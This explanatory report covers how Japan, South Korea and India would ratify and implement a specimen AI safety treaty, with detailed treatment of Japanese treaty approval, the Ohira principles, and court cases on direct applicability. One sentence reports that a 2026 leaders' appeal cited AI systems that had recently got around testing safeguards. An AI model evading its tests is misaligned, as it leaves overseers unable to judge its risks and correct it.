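# Treaty approval and implementation of AI commitments in Japan, South Korea and India

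## What must happen before an AI agreement binds a company

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) creates duties between states. The companies that build AI systems are not parties to it, and a court will not ordinarily fine a company because its government broke the agreement. Before the agreement can bind companies, each state that joins must put it into effect under its own constitution, through its parliament, statutes and regulators. Japan, South Korea and India do this differently, which affects how soon a developer (a company that trains an AI model or offers it as a service) would have to comply.

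### From negotiation to penalty

Officials negotiate a text, and a minister or head of government signs it. Signing usually commits the state to very little. Under article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on how treaties work, a state that has signed but not yet ratified need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. India has not joined the convention, but governments widely treat its main rules as customary law.

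Parliament must next approve the agreement, if the constitution requires it for that type of agreement. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally agreeing to be bound by what it has signed. "Ratification" here also covers acceptance and accession, which have the same effect. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them.

An AI treaty may bind a state to its treaty partners before it places any duty on developers. For a developer to be bound, the treaty must have legal force inside the country, a regulator must have the power to act on it, a rule must state exactly what the developer has to do, and there must be a penalty for refusing.

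A state might ratify an agreement to halt dangerous training runs before its parliament has passed any law on the subject. A minister who ordered a developer to stop a run would then have no statutory power to do so, and the developer could lawfully continue. The state would be in breach of its obligations to its partners, and article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using its domestic law as an excuse. Governments that foresee this problem often get the domestic law passed before they ratify.

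### How a treaty enters domestic law

Japan and South Korea are broadly monist and India is dualist. In a monist system, a ratified treaty is part of domestic law, so a Dutch judge can apply a sufficiently precise treaty provision even if no Dutch statute repeats it. In a dualist system, a treaty has domestic force only once a statute gives it effect. Britain, for example, ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but its courts could not directly enforce the convention rights until the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect in 2000.

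Even under a monist constitution, whether a treaty puts a duty on a company depends largely on its wording. A treaty provision is directly applicable if a court or agency can apply it to a case without a further statute. The provisions of the Montreal Convention of 1999 that fix an airline's liability to an injured passenger are directly applicable, but a clause requiring states to "take appropriate measures" is not. An AI agreement would probably contain many clauses of the vaguer sort, since states disagree about which agency should regulate AI and how.

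A treaty's rank in domestic law determines whether it prevails over a conflicting statute. Directly applicable treaty provisions override acts of parliament in the Netherlands, while in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty.

States put a treaty into practice mostly through an implementing statute, an act of parliament that turns the treaty's duties into duties, powers and penalties in domestic law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, with criminal offences, powers for inspectors and prison sentences. Even monist states usually need such a statute to impose penalties, since treaties seldom fix the size of a fine and criminal punishment generally needs a basis in legislation. If a suitable statute already exists, the government can sometimes fill in the details without passing a new one, through a delegated rule, a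 binding rule that it makes under the existing statute.

A government can also join an international agreement without asking parliament to approve it, through what is called an executive agreement. President Obama did this in 2016 when he accepted the Paris climate agreement without sending it to the Senate. An executive agreement lets a state commit to other states faster, but it gives regulators at home no new powers.

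### The specimen agreement

The agreement below is invented. No state has signed or proposed it, and it serves as a worked example for all three legal systems. Each state that ratifies it must ensure that:

1. a developer notifies the government before it starts a training run above 10^26 operations;
2. a developer reports serious incidents to the government within 72 hours;
3. data centres admit international inspectors;
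4. nobody exports model weights or advanced chips without a government licence;
5. a developer stops a training run when the government orders it to, and faces a penalty if it refuses.

The threshold in duty 1 is 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might get 40 percent of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 2.9 million days, to reach the threshold, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days. Duty 1 therefore applies to companies that have very large clusters or are willing to train for much longer, and nearly all universities and start-ups fall below the threshold.

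Duty 2 resembles the rule in the European Union's data protection law that gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach. A statute would still have to define a serious incident and specify when the reporting period begins. Duty 3 is the only one that brings foreign officials onto private premises, so it raises questions of property, trade secrets and sovereignty that a reporting duty does not.

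The model weights in duty 4 are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Many states already license exports of sensitive technology, so a government may only have to add weights to its list of controlled items. Duty 5 is the most intrusive because it lets an official halt an investment that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer will want to know what evidence the official needs, how long the halt can last, and which court can hear its objection.

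### What exists in December 2026

No agreement with duties of this kind is known to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no compute threshold and does not require inspections or export licences.

The other instruments are voluntary. The Hiroshima process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits. In May 2024, leaders at a summit in Seoul adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. Japan and South Korea took part, but India did not. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety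 Science* (2024), published by the UK government, affirms the same group's support for joint work on safety research.

Sixteen companies made separate promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The sixteen included two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, but no Japanese or Indian companies.

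Pressure for something stronger grew in 2026. In September leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to an AFP report, The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Their appeal, published in Helsinki as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest current capability.)

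Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The signatories made three commitments, set out in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, and will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.
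- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. Policy makers recognise that the law should clarify who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders.
- They will share information on serious incidents and support rapid alert systems, and policy makers will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

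The declaration is not legally binding. It has no clause on ratification or entry into force and sets no penalty. Chief executives signed it beside heads of government, although private companies cannot ordinarily conclude treaties. The Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that it contains no shared limits on risk.

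| Specimen duty | Nearest commitment in the Paris declaration | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice before large training runs | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Any notice before training; any compute threshold |
| 2. Incident reports within 72 hours | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and timely information | A deadline; a firm duty to report |
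| 3. International inspectors | Developers support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | State-backed inspectors; access to data centres |
| 4. Export licences | None | The whole duty |
| 5. Stop on government order | Developers build shutdown mechanisms | A government's power to give the order; a penalty |

In one passage that points towards binding law, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. The effect of this commitment in a given country depends on whether an authority there has set any standards and can enforce them.

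Accounts of who signed differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc counted the same six a day later. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. On 11 November, Ziegler reported on the German-language site Sumikai that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan had called for more AI safety but had not signed the final document (*Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026).

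Japan very probably did sign, because the Dutch list is the better evidence. It comes from a signatory government and appears to belong to a later version of the document than the Canadian one. The Dutch text includes verification among the urgent priorities, as does the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian text does not contain the word. The Canadian page also has a notice that the statement remained open to new endorsements and was being updated. Ziegler's report is dated a day after the Dutch list but matches the earlier situation. A Jiji Press dispatch, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), covers Takaichi's remarks by video link but does not mention the signature.

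South Korea, India, the United States and China are on neither list. Stanciuc named Google and Meta as notable absentees among the companies. Those that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer, is on the Canadian list of ten companies but not on the Dutch list of nine, and the reason is unclear.

India and Japan had both signed another non-binding statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, in Paris in February 2025, according to the signatory list that CNW (2025) distributed. India's absence therefore does not amount to a general refusal to sign such texts.

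Governments can impose requirements on developers without a treaty if existing law gives them the power. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. This case parallels duty 4 and suggests that a country's existing legal powers matter as much as how quickly its diplomats can sign a treaty.

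### Why Japan, South Korea and India

The United States and China host the leading AI developers, so an agreement without them would leave out most frontier training. But training runs can move to other countries, and chips pass through several countries on their way to a data centre. Japan, South Korea and India each control something that an AI agreement would need to cover.

Japan's influence in AI comes mostly from its role in the supply chain. By common industry estimates, its companies make roughly a third of the world's chipmaking equipment and about half of its chipmaking materials. Investors valued Sakana AI, its best-known young developer, at about $2.65 billion in November 2025, which is small compared with the American laboratories. The government is also active in diplomacy. Takaichi wants Japan to host an AI summit soon, and in July 2026 she announced a review of the country's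 AI law so that the state can evaluate high-performance models, as recorded by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (首相官邸, 2026) in *人工知能戦略本部* ("AI Strategy Headquarters").

South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK hynix had 62 percent of that market and Samsung 17 percent in the second quarter of 2025. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 AI processors to the South Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver, mostly in blocks of about 50,000. Even if its processors ran only as fast as the older H100, one such block could pass the specimen agreement's threshold in about 58 days. Duty 1 could therefore apply to South Korean developers fairly soon.

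India matters more as a host and a market. The public IndiaAI Mission had gathered more than 38,000 AI processors by late 2025 for researchers and companies to rent at subsidised rates. A single run using all of them at H100 speed would cross the threshold in about eleven weeks, but several private providers hold the chips and share them among many users. Foreign investment may add capacity faster. In October 2025 Google announced it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Duties 3 and 5 would therefore fall partly on foreign companies operating in India.

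## Japan: deciding whether the Diet must approve

Japan's parliament, the Diet, has a lower house, the House of Representatives, and an upper house, the House of Councillors. The Meiji Constitution of 1889 left treaties to the Emperor. Article 73(3) of the 1946 Constitution gives the Cabinet the power to conclude them, on condition that it "obtain prior or, depending on circumstances, subsequent approval of the Diet". This English wording appears in the *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Japan*, by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the Centre for International Law. Governments today nearly always seek the Diet's approval before they ratify.

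Article 73(3) requires the Diet to approve treaties but does not define a treaty. Read literally, it might cover every agreement with a foreign government, even an exchange of letters about a grant for a school. But Article 73(2) gives the Cabinet the task of managing foreign affairs, and governments rely on it to conclude lesser agreements without the Diet. Because some agreements are exempt, as Ebara notes in *A Study on the Origins of the Government's Opinion*, the text of Article 73(3) does not show which ones need approval. Japan decides this with a test that Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira stated in 1974.

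### The Ohira principles

In 1973 the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee examined changes to a nuclear agreement with the United States. A later exchange of notes, a pair of matching letters that together form an agreement, could alter the limit on the enriched uranium that Japan received. The committee asked the Foreign Ministry to explain how it handled such notes in general. Ohira answered on 20 February 1974, and the committee's record of that day contains the full statement. In translation, he listed three categories of agreement that need the Diet's approval:

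- **Matters of law** (*hōritsu jikō*). An agreement belongs here if it creates "a need for new legislative measures" or "a need to maintain existing domestic law". Ohira derived this category from Article 41 of the Constitution, which makes the Diet the sole law-making body. He added agreements that affect sovereignty as a whole, such as a transfer of territory.
- **Fiscal matters** (*zaisei jikō*). These are agreements that oblige Japan to spend more than a budget or statute already allows. Article 85 requires a Diet resolution before the state spends money or takes on debt.
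- **Political importance.** An agreement may need neither a law nor money and still require approval if it legally defines the basic relations between Japan and another state, or among states generally, and for that reason requires ratification before it takes effect. Ohira meant ratification in the narrow sense, the most solemn way for a state to give its consent, and distinguished it from acceptance or signature.

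A tax treaty is a typical agreement on matters of law. The 2009 agreement under which Japan helped pay to move American marines from Okinawa to Guam created fiscal obligations. The 1978 peace and friendship treaty with China is the usual example of a politically important agreement.

Ohira's test comes from a government statement to a committee and has no basis in statute, but governments have followed it for half a century. Japan repeated it in August 2026 in its reply to the Council of Europe's questionnaire *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026).

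The phrase about maintaining existing law makes the test much broader. If a Japanese statute already does everything a treaty requires, the Diet has nothing to enact. It must still approve the treaty, because after ratification it could not repeal the statute without putting Japan in breach.

### What the Cabinet can conclude alone

An agreement outside the three categories is an executive agreement, which Japanese officials call an administrative agreement or arrangement. Ohira said the Cabinet could conclude an agreement on its own if it could carry out the agreement within treaties the Diet had approved, existing domestic law, or a budget the Diet had passed. Japan gives much of its development aid this way, through exchanges of notes that draw on money already in the budget.

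The boundary can be unclear, because even an agreement that a ministry carries out under an existing statute depends on that statute staying in force. Whether the Diet must approve probably depends on what Japan promises. If Japan promises a result that only a statute can secure, it commits the Diet to keeping that statute. Drafters can avoid the need for Diet approval for some agreements by making cooperation subject to the laws in force, which leaves the Diet free to change those laws.

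### From the Foreign Ministry to the Diet

The Foreign Ministry negotiates a treaty and decides which category it belongs to. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, then checks the text against Japanese law. For a treaty that needs the Diet's approval, this happens before signature. According to Japan's reply to the Council of Europe, the Cabinet makes separate decisions to sign the treaty and to submit it to the Diet. If a multilateral treaty needs no signature, the Cabinet makes only the second decision.

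Officials explain the treaty to the ruling and opposition parties before the Diet begins its work, according to *The Current Practice of Making and Applying International Agreements in Japan* (2019) by Tadaatsu Mori, who headed the ministry's Treaties Division from 2015 to 2017. In each house, a committee examines the treaty and votes before the full house does. The Diet sometimes bundles several treaties together, which saves time on uncontroversial ones. The government holds that the Diet may approve or refuse a treaty but may not rewrite it, since the other states have already agreed to the text.

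Once the Diet approves a treaty, the Cabinet can ratify it. The Emperor attests the instrument of ratification, a formality he performs on the Cabinet's advice, and the government publishes the treaty in the official gazette.

An executive agreement needs only consultation with the Cabinet Legislation Bureau and one Cabinet decision, and it can enter into force on the day of signature. A treaty that requires the Diet's approval realistically cannot enter into force that quickly, but Japan can apply parts of it provisionally while the Diet considers it, if the treaty provides for this and existing laws, treaties and budgets cover those parts.

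### When the two houses disagree

If the two houses cannot agree on a treaty, the lower house prevails, because Article 61 applies Article 60's budget rule to treaties. Ordinary bills, including the statute that implements a treaty, fall under Article 59, which gives the upper house much more power to obstruct them.

| Situation | Treaty (Articles 60 and 61) | Ordinary bill (Article 59) |
|---|---|---|
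| The upper house rejects it | A joint committee of both houses seeks agreement; if it fails, the lower house's decision stands | The lower house must pass the bill again by two-thirds of the members present |
| The upper house takes no final vote | The lower house's decision stands after 30 days | After 60 days the lower house may treat the delay as a rejection, and then needs the same two-thirds vote |
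| Votes the lower house needs to prevail, if all 465 members vote | 233 | 310 |

Both periods run from the day the upper house receives the text and exclude recesses. A government that expects resistance will want the lower house to approve a treaty at least 30 days before the session ends, because unfinished business normally lapses with the session. Treaties may start in either house, because Article 61 does not extend to them the rule that the budget must go to the lower house first.

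The revised security treaty with the United States passed this way in 1960. The lower house approved it in May amid mass protests, and the approval became final 30 days later without an upper house vote. In 2009 the opposition-controlled upper house rejected the Guam agreement, but the lower house's approval prevailed. The government had faced a harder task in January 2008 with a bill to resume refuelling foreign warships in the Indian Ocean. The upper house voted the bill down, and it became law only because the governing coalition held two-thirds of the seats in the lower house.

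A treaty can therefore pass while its implementing statute stalls. Suppose the Cabinet submits the specimen agreement and an implementing bill together, and the upper house opposes both. The Cabinet can secure approval of the agreement in about a month with a simple majority in the lower house. To pass the bill, it needs either a two-thirds majority in the lower house or a change of mind in the upper house. Japanese governments usually delay ratification until the implementing bill passes, which allows the upper house to hold up the treaty by blocking the bill.

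### Applying the test to the specimen agreement

The Diet would have to approve the whole specimen agreement if even one of its five duties fell into one of Ohira's categories, and at least four do.

Duties 1 and 2 would compel companies to notify the government of large training runs and report serious incidents. Japan's AI law, which the Diet enacted in May 2025, allows the government to investigate AI service providers and give them guidance. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes the government's authority under that law as weak. Compulsory notices and a 72-hour deadline would need new legislation, so both duties concern matters of law.

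Duty 5, the order to stop a training run, is the clearest case. It requires a new power over private business and a penalty for refusal. Article 73(6) of the Constitution bars the Cabinet from including penalties in its orders unless a statute authorises them, so the Cabinet could not create this duty by itself.

Duty 3 also needs a statute, because a data centre's owner could otherwise refuse to let foreign inspectors in. The Cabinet could perhaps arrange visits with the owner's consent under an executive agreement, but the specimen agreement requires access even without it. Duty 3 might also involve fiscal matters, if Japan had to help pay for an international inspectorate that its budget didn't cover.

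Duty 4 is harder to classify. Japan already licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and the government can add items to the control list without a new act. If it can cover both advanced chips and model weights this way, it needs no new legislation. But the specimen agreement requires Japan to have a licensing system as long as it remains a party, so the Diet would have to keep the act or something like it. Under Ohira's wording, that obligation is enough to require Diet approval. A weaker promise, to control these exports "in accordance with existing law", could probably go into an executive agreement.

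The government could therefore move faster on exports by putting a weaker version of duty 4 into a separate executive agreement and sending the other duties to the Diet. If the specimen agreement allowed provisional application, Japan could instead begin licensing these exports before the Diet voted on the whole agreement.

Passing domestic legislation first would not remove the need for Diet approval. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would amend the AI law to add penalties and strengthen the state's authority, and would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The outline, as Jiji Press reported it, does not mention notice before training or a power to stop a training run. Even if the final law contained both, the Diet would still have to approve the specimen agreement, because it would commit Japan to maintaining that law.

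The specimen agreement already needs Diet approval because it involves matters of law, so the government would not need to decide whether it also falls under the category of political importance. The agreement meets that category's ratification requirement, but it regulates only one technology, and lawyers could dispute whether that amounts to defining the basic relations among states.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

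Japan has signed one binding treaty on AI, a convention of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Negotiations began in 2022, with Japan as an observer, and Japan signed on 11 February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. The Council of Europe (2025) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

Japan has not ratified the convention. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The Cabinet does not appear to have submitted the convention to the Diet in the 20 months since Japan signed it. Japan is under little outside pressure to hurry, because the convention is not in force anywhere. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of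 Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more, including at least three from member states.

Japanese law would probably require the Diet to approve the convention. According to a summary Japan's Foreign Ministry published in April 2025, each party must record relevant information about AI systems, give people a way to complain to a competent authority, and have a supervisory body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Japan might be able to meet some of these requirements with existing laws and agencies, but it would have to keep those laws and agencies in place.

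How much new law Japan needs also depends on a choice that the convention leaves to each party. Its rules apply directly to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, a party may apply the same rules or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The European Union declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through its AI Act, and Norway also chose to apply the rules to private companies. The Dutch database shows no declaration from Japan. If Japan takes the second, looser option, it may not need to place new duties on developers.

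### The 2025 investment memorandum

In July 2025 the United States agreed to lower tariffs on Japanese goods, and Japan agreed in return to make $550 billion available for investment in the United States, in sectors including semiconductors and AI. At about 148 yen to the dollar, that was roughly 70 percent of Japan's general budget for the year. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 4 September, and the Diet did not vote on it.

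Under the memorandum, the American president selects each investment after a recommendation from a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. Japan may decline, but it would receive a smaller share of the returns until the United States has recovered the shortfall, and the president may raise tariffs on Japanese imports. Paragraph 21 calls the memorandum an "administrative understanding" that creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Either government may end it at any time by written notice.

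The Ohira principles apply only to agreements that bind Japan in international law, so on the government's reading the memorandum falls outside them. Its terms also avoid the main triggers for Diet approval. According to a Japanese government summary of the July deal, Japan did not cut its tariffs, and its promise to buy more American rice stayed within an existing import scheme. State-backed financial institutions would provide the money through investments, loans and guarantees. Since Japan can refuse each investment, it has no legal duty to spend beyond its budget.

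Refusal could still be very expensive, because a tariff increase on Japanese cars could do more damage than a finding that Japan had broken a minor treaty. The Ohira principles do not account for that kind of pressure. The Diet could only question ministers. In February 2026, after the US Supreme Court struck down the president's "reciprocal" tariffs, Takaichi defended the pledge in the upper house as "mutually beneficial", according to the Asia News Network's *Japan’ PM Takaichi speaks on new U.S. tariff in Upper House* (2026).

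### The criticism that governments can avoid the Diet

Members of the Diet have long objected that the government can choose a form of agreement that does not require their vote. On 4 March 1974, two weeks after Ohira's statement, a member named Ishino raised this problem in the Foreign Affairs Committee. He said that if the government concluded an agreement without the Diet, and the Diet later found that it could not approve it, the agreement would still have international effect. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention supports his concern, since it lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty on such grounds only if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule of the state's own law.

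Ohira had already given the government's main reply, which was that an agreement's content decides whether it needs Diet approval, even if it is called an exchange of notes. An executive agreement must also stay within laws, treaties and budgets that the Diet has approved, so the Diet has in a sense consented in advance. Ohira promised to keep members informed by sending the committee important follow-up arrangements to treaties that the Diet had approved. Japan also publishes its binding executive agreements in the official gazette.

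This reply answers the complaint about labels fairly well, but the Foreign Ministry still judges the content of its own agreements, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which it consults, is also part of the executive. The reply also does not cover non-binding texts, which need no Diet vote because the government has decided not to create legal obligations. The Democratic Party For the People, an opposition party, drafted a bill that would oblige the government to report to the Diet on major trade negotiations, but it would not give members any power of approval.

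The investment memorandum is weaker evidence than it first appears that the government deliberately avoided a Diet vote. According to the minutes of a government meeting on 9 September 2025, Ryosei Akazawa, the minister who signed it, told colleagues that Japan had consistently said no joint document was necessary. He said that Japan waited for the Americans to ask for one and pressed for the tariff cuts in exchange. Bargaining therefore explains at least part of the choice, though the government may also have wanted to avoid a vote. Mori considers Ohira's formula extremely well crafted but accepts that the need to manage a growing range of foreign business has strained it.

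A government that wanted to regulate AI developers would gain little by concluding a treaty without Diet approval, since it would still need the Diet to pass a statute for any new power over them.

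## Japan: what a treaty does in court and what still needs a statute

Once Japan has ratified a treaty, the Emperor promulgates it, and it becomes part of Japanese law without a further statute. The basis is Article 98(2) of the Constitution, under which treaties and "established laws of nations shall be faithfully observed". Since the Second World War, Japanese lawyers have read this clause as the rule that brings treaties into domestic law, although, as Ebara points out in an article about it, it seems to state only the obvious point that Japan will keep its treaties.

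A ratified AI agreement would gain this status automatically, but that alone would not allow a court or ministry to enforce it against a developer.

### The answer to the Netherlands in 1906

Japan already received treaties in this way under the Meiji Constitution. In 1906 the Dutch government asked whether a ratified treaty bound Japanese courts, officials and citizens at once or needed a law first. *Treaties and the Constitution* (Sato, 1968) quotes the reply, which said that a treaty had the force of domestic law once the Emperor promulgated it and that conflicting laws were to be "regarded as changed automatically".

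The reply also stated that each state had to legislate when the parties to a treaty promised to supplement their domestic law. The specimen agreement contains such a promise, because each party "must ensure" that developers do certain things.

When the Diet debated the new Constitution in 1946, the minister Tokujiro Kanamori said it did not change the validity of treaties in domestic law. The American occupation authorities had drafted an article, modelled on the US Constitution, that made the Constitution "and the laws and treaties made in pursuance hereof" the supreme law. The House of Representatives removed the reference to laws and treaties and added the article's present second paragraph, partly to show that Japan would respect international law in future.

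### Below the Constitution, above statutes

Article 98(2) does not specify where treaties rank. *International Human Rights Law in Constitutional Cases* (Matsuda, 2025) describes the prevailing view as placing them below the Constitution and above statutes.

The main argument for placing treaties above statutes is the duty of faithful observance. If a later statute could override a treaty, the Diet could break Japan's promises by passing a law. The 1906 reply supports the same view. One objection is that when the upper house refuses, a treaty needs fewer votes than an ordinary bill, so it could override statutes that had needed wider support. The objection has some force, but courts rarely have to address it because they seldom find a treaty provision they can apply against a statute.

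Some scholars have argued that treaties rank above even the Constitution. They rely on Article 98(2), on the Constitution's commitment to international cooperation, and on Article 81, which omits treaties from the list of acts the Supreme Court may review. Sato rejects this view. The power to review treaties is separate from their rank, and Article 99 obliges ministers and Diet members to uphold the Constitution. Amending the Constitution is also much harder than approving a treaty, because it requires a two-thirds vote of all members of each house and a referendum. A government could avoid both requirements if treaties ranked higher.

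The Supreme Court addressed the issue in the Sunagawa case. In July 1957, protesters against a runway extension knocked down a fence and entered the American air base at Tachikawa. Prosecutors charged seven of them under a special criminal statute that protected American bases. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in March 1959. It held that keeping American forces in Japan violated Article 9, which bars the country from maintaining "war potential", and that the criminal statute was therefore invalid.

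The Supreme Court reversed this judgment in December 1959. It held that the security treaty with the United States was so closely tied to Japan's existence as a sovereign nation that courts could not review it unless it was patently unconstitutional. The Court found that it was not patently unconstitutional. Three justices thought that courts should be able to review every treaty. One of them, Katsushige Kotani, argued that the majority's exception existed "only in name", because no treaty that experts had negotiated and the Diet had approved would contain a defect obvious to everyone.

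Sato infers from the majority's reasoning that treaties rank below the Constitution and that courts may review the less political ones. An agreement on AI training would probably count as less political, so a developer could ask a court to decide whether it violates the constitutional protection of property. The case also shows criminal liability coming from a statute. The prosecutors relied on one because the security treaty did not itself make entering a base a crime.

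### When a court can apply a treaty provision

A treaty's rank helps a litigant only if the court will apply the provision at issue. The Tokyo District Court set out the conditions for this in a March 2016 case about pork tariffs. Japan's tariff on cheap pork makes up the difference between the import price and a reference price, so an importer pays less by declaring a higher price. A meat company had done this in 823 declarations, and customs demanded a further 5.96 billion yen. The company argued that the tariff broke a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule against minimum import prices and was therefore void under Article 98(2).

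The court accepted that treaties prevail over statutes, but it treated direct applicability as a separate question to decide provision by provision. It set two conditions:

- **Intent.** The state must have concluded the treaty on the understanding that the provision would apply directly in domestic law. A court can infer this from the wording, the treaty's structure, the negotiations and the way the state carried it out.
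- **Clarity and completeness.** The provision must be clear enough to apply without further legislation. It must also be complete, with the authorities and procedures needed to carry it out.

The court based its clarity requirement on the separation of powers, because a judge who filled in a vague provision would be making law. The company had argued that treaties should apply directly unless the parties had excluded this, and Watanabe's *Impact of International Human Rights Standards on National Legislation* states the condition of intent in much the same way. The court disagreed, reasoning that a state's intention to keep a treaty does not show that it wanted its courts to apply the text.

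The company lost because the court found no intent for the WTO rule to apply directly. WTO members settle disputes mainly by negotiation, the United States and the European Union do not let their courts apply WTO rules directly, and Japan had amended its statutes to carry out the rule. But the court accepted that Japan's schedule of maximum tariff rates, which belongs to the same set of agreements, applies directly. The rates are precise, and the government had told the Diet before joining that the schedule would apply directly.

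### Three more cases

Soviet forces took about 600,000 Japanese soldiers prisoner in 1945 and put them to forced labour in Siberia, where some 60,000 died. Former prisoners later sued the Japanese government for compensation, relying partly on the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war and on customary law. The Tokyo High Court rejected their appeal in March 1993, according to *International Law*, a digest of that year's judgments by Ohata, Suzuki and Miura. It held that the convention did not apply retroactively to the Second World War and that its compensation rules had not become customary law.

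The High Court also found the rules too unclear to apply, because they did not settle what the state should compensate, how much it should pay or how. It expected greater clarity where a country already had similar institutions, since a treaty must then fit existing law. This reasoning would count against a court applying an AI agreement directly, because Japan already has an AI law. The Supreme Court dismissed the prisoners' final appeal in 1997.

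The Nishijin necktie case concerned a direct conflict between a treaty and a statute. In 1976 the Diet amended a law on silk prices so that, in principle, only a state corporation could import raw silk. Weavers of necktie fabric in Kyoto's Nishijin district then had to pay about twice the world price for silk. They sued the state for roughly 370 million yen, according to the translation of the final judgment by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. They argued that the law violated their economic freedom under the Constitution and broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

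The Kyoto District Court ruled against them in 1984. It thought a GATT exception for emergency measures covered the import restrictions. Even if Japan had broken the agreement, the court said, other states could ask for consultations or retaliate, but the statute would remain valid in Japan. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1990. In a judgment of only 25 lines, as Tezuka notes in a commentary, it approved the lower court's handling of GATT without adding reasons. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on treaties in general, but it left in force a statute that was open to challenge under a higher-ranking treaty.

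Claimants have had more success with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which states many individual rights in terms that a judge can apply. A foreign resident of Kyoto refused to give fingerprints under the Alien Registration Law and sued over the arrest that followed. The Osaka High Court held in 1994 that the covenant was in principle directly applicable and that conflicting domestic laws had no effect. It found that photographing, fingerprinting and searching the claimant in custody was not degrading treatment under Article 7, but it awarded damages over the arrest. In 1998 the Supreme Court set the award aside because it considered the arrest lawful.

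Hamamoto (2002), in lecture notes for Kobe University, lists this judgment and three others as clearly accepting direct application. One of the others concerned the Nibutani Dam in Hokkaido, for which the government had expropriated land of the indigenous Ainu people. The Sapporo District Court held in 1997 that officials had failed to give proper weight to Ainu culture, which Article 27 of the covenant protects. Watanabe, however, thinks the court used Article 27 only to interpret the Constitution. Either way, it is hard to turn such victories into settled law, because litigants have no right to appeal to the Supreme Court on the ground that a judgment violates a treaty.

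### What a treaty cannot do to a company

Japan's system is broadly monist, but a treaty can do less to a company than the term implies. In the covenant cases, private people used a treaty to defend themselves against the state. An AI agreement would instead have to let the state impose duties on private companies.

In a 1993 Osaka case, a flat owner refused to rent to a Korean permanent resident because of his nationality. The man sued the owner, the estate agents and Osaka Prefecture, whose governor, he argued, should have inspected and regulated the agents. He won damages under the civil law principle of good faith, but his arguments from the two United Nations human rights covenants failed. The Osaka District Court held that the covenants require state bodies to take measures but have no direct effect between private persons, and that they gave the governor no power to inspect or regulate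 the agents. Ohata and Suzuki, who comment on the case in the digest, would have preferred the court to interpret each provision separately. Even on their approach, a treaty clause would have to confer a power of inspection fairly explicitly before an official could use it.

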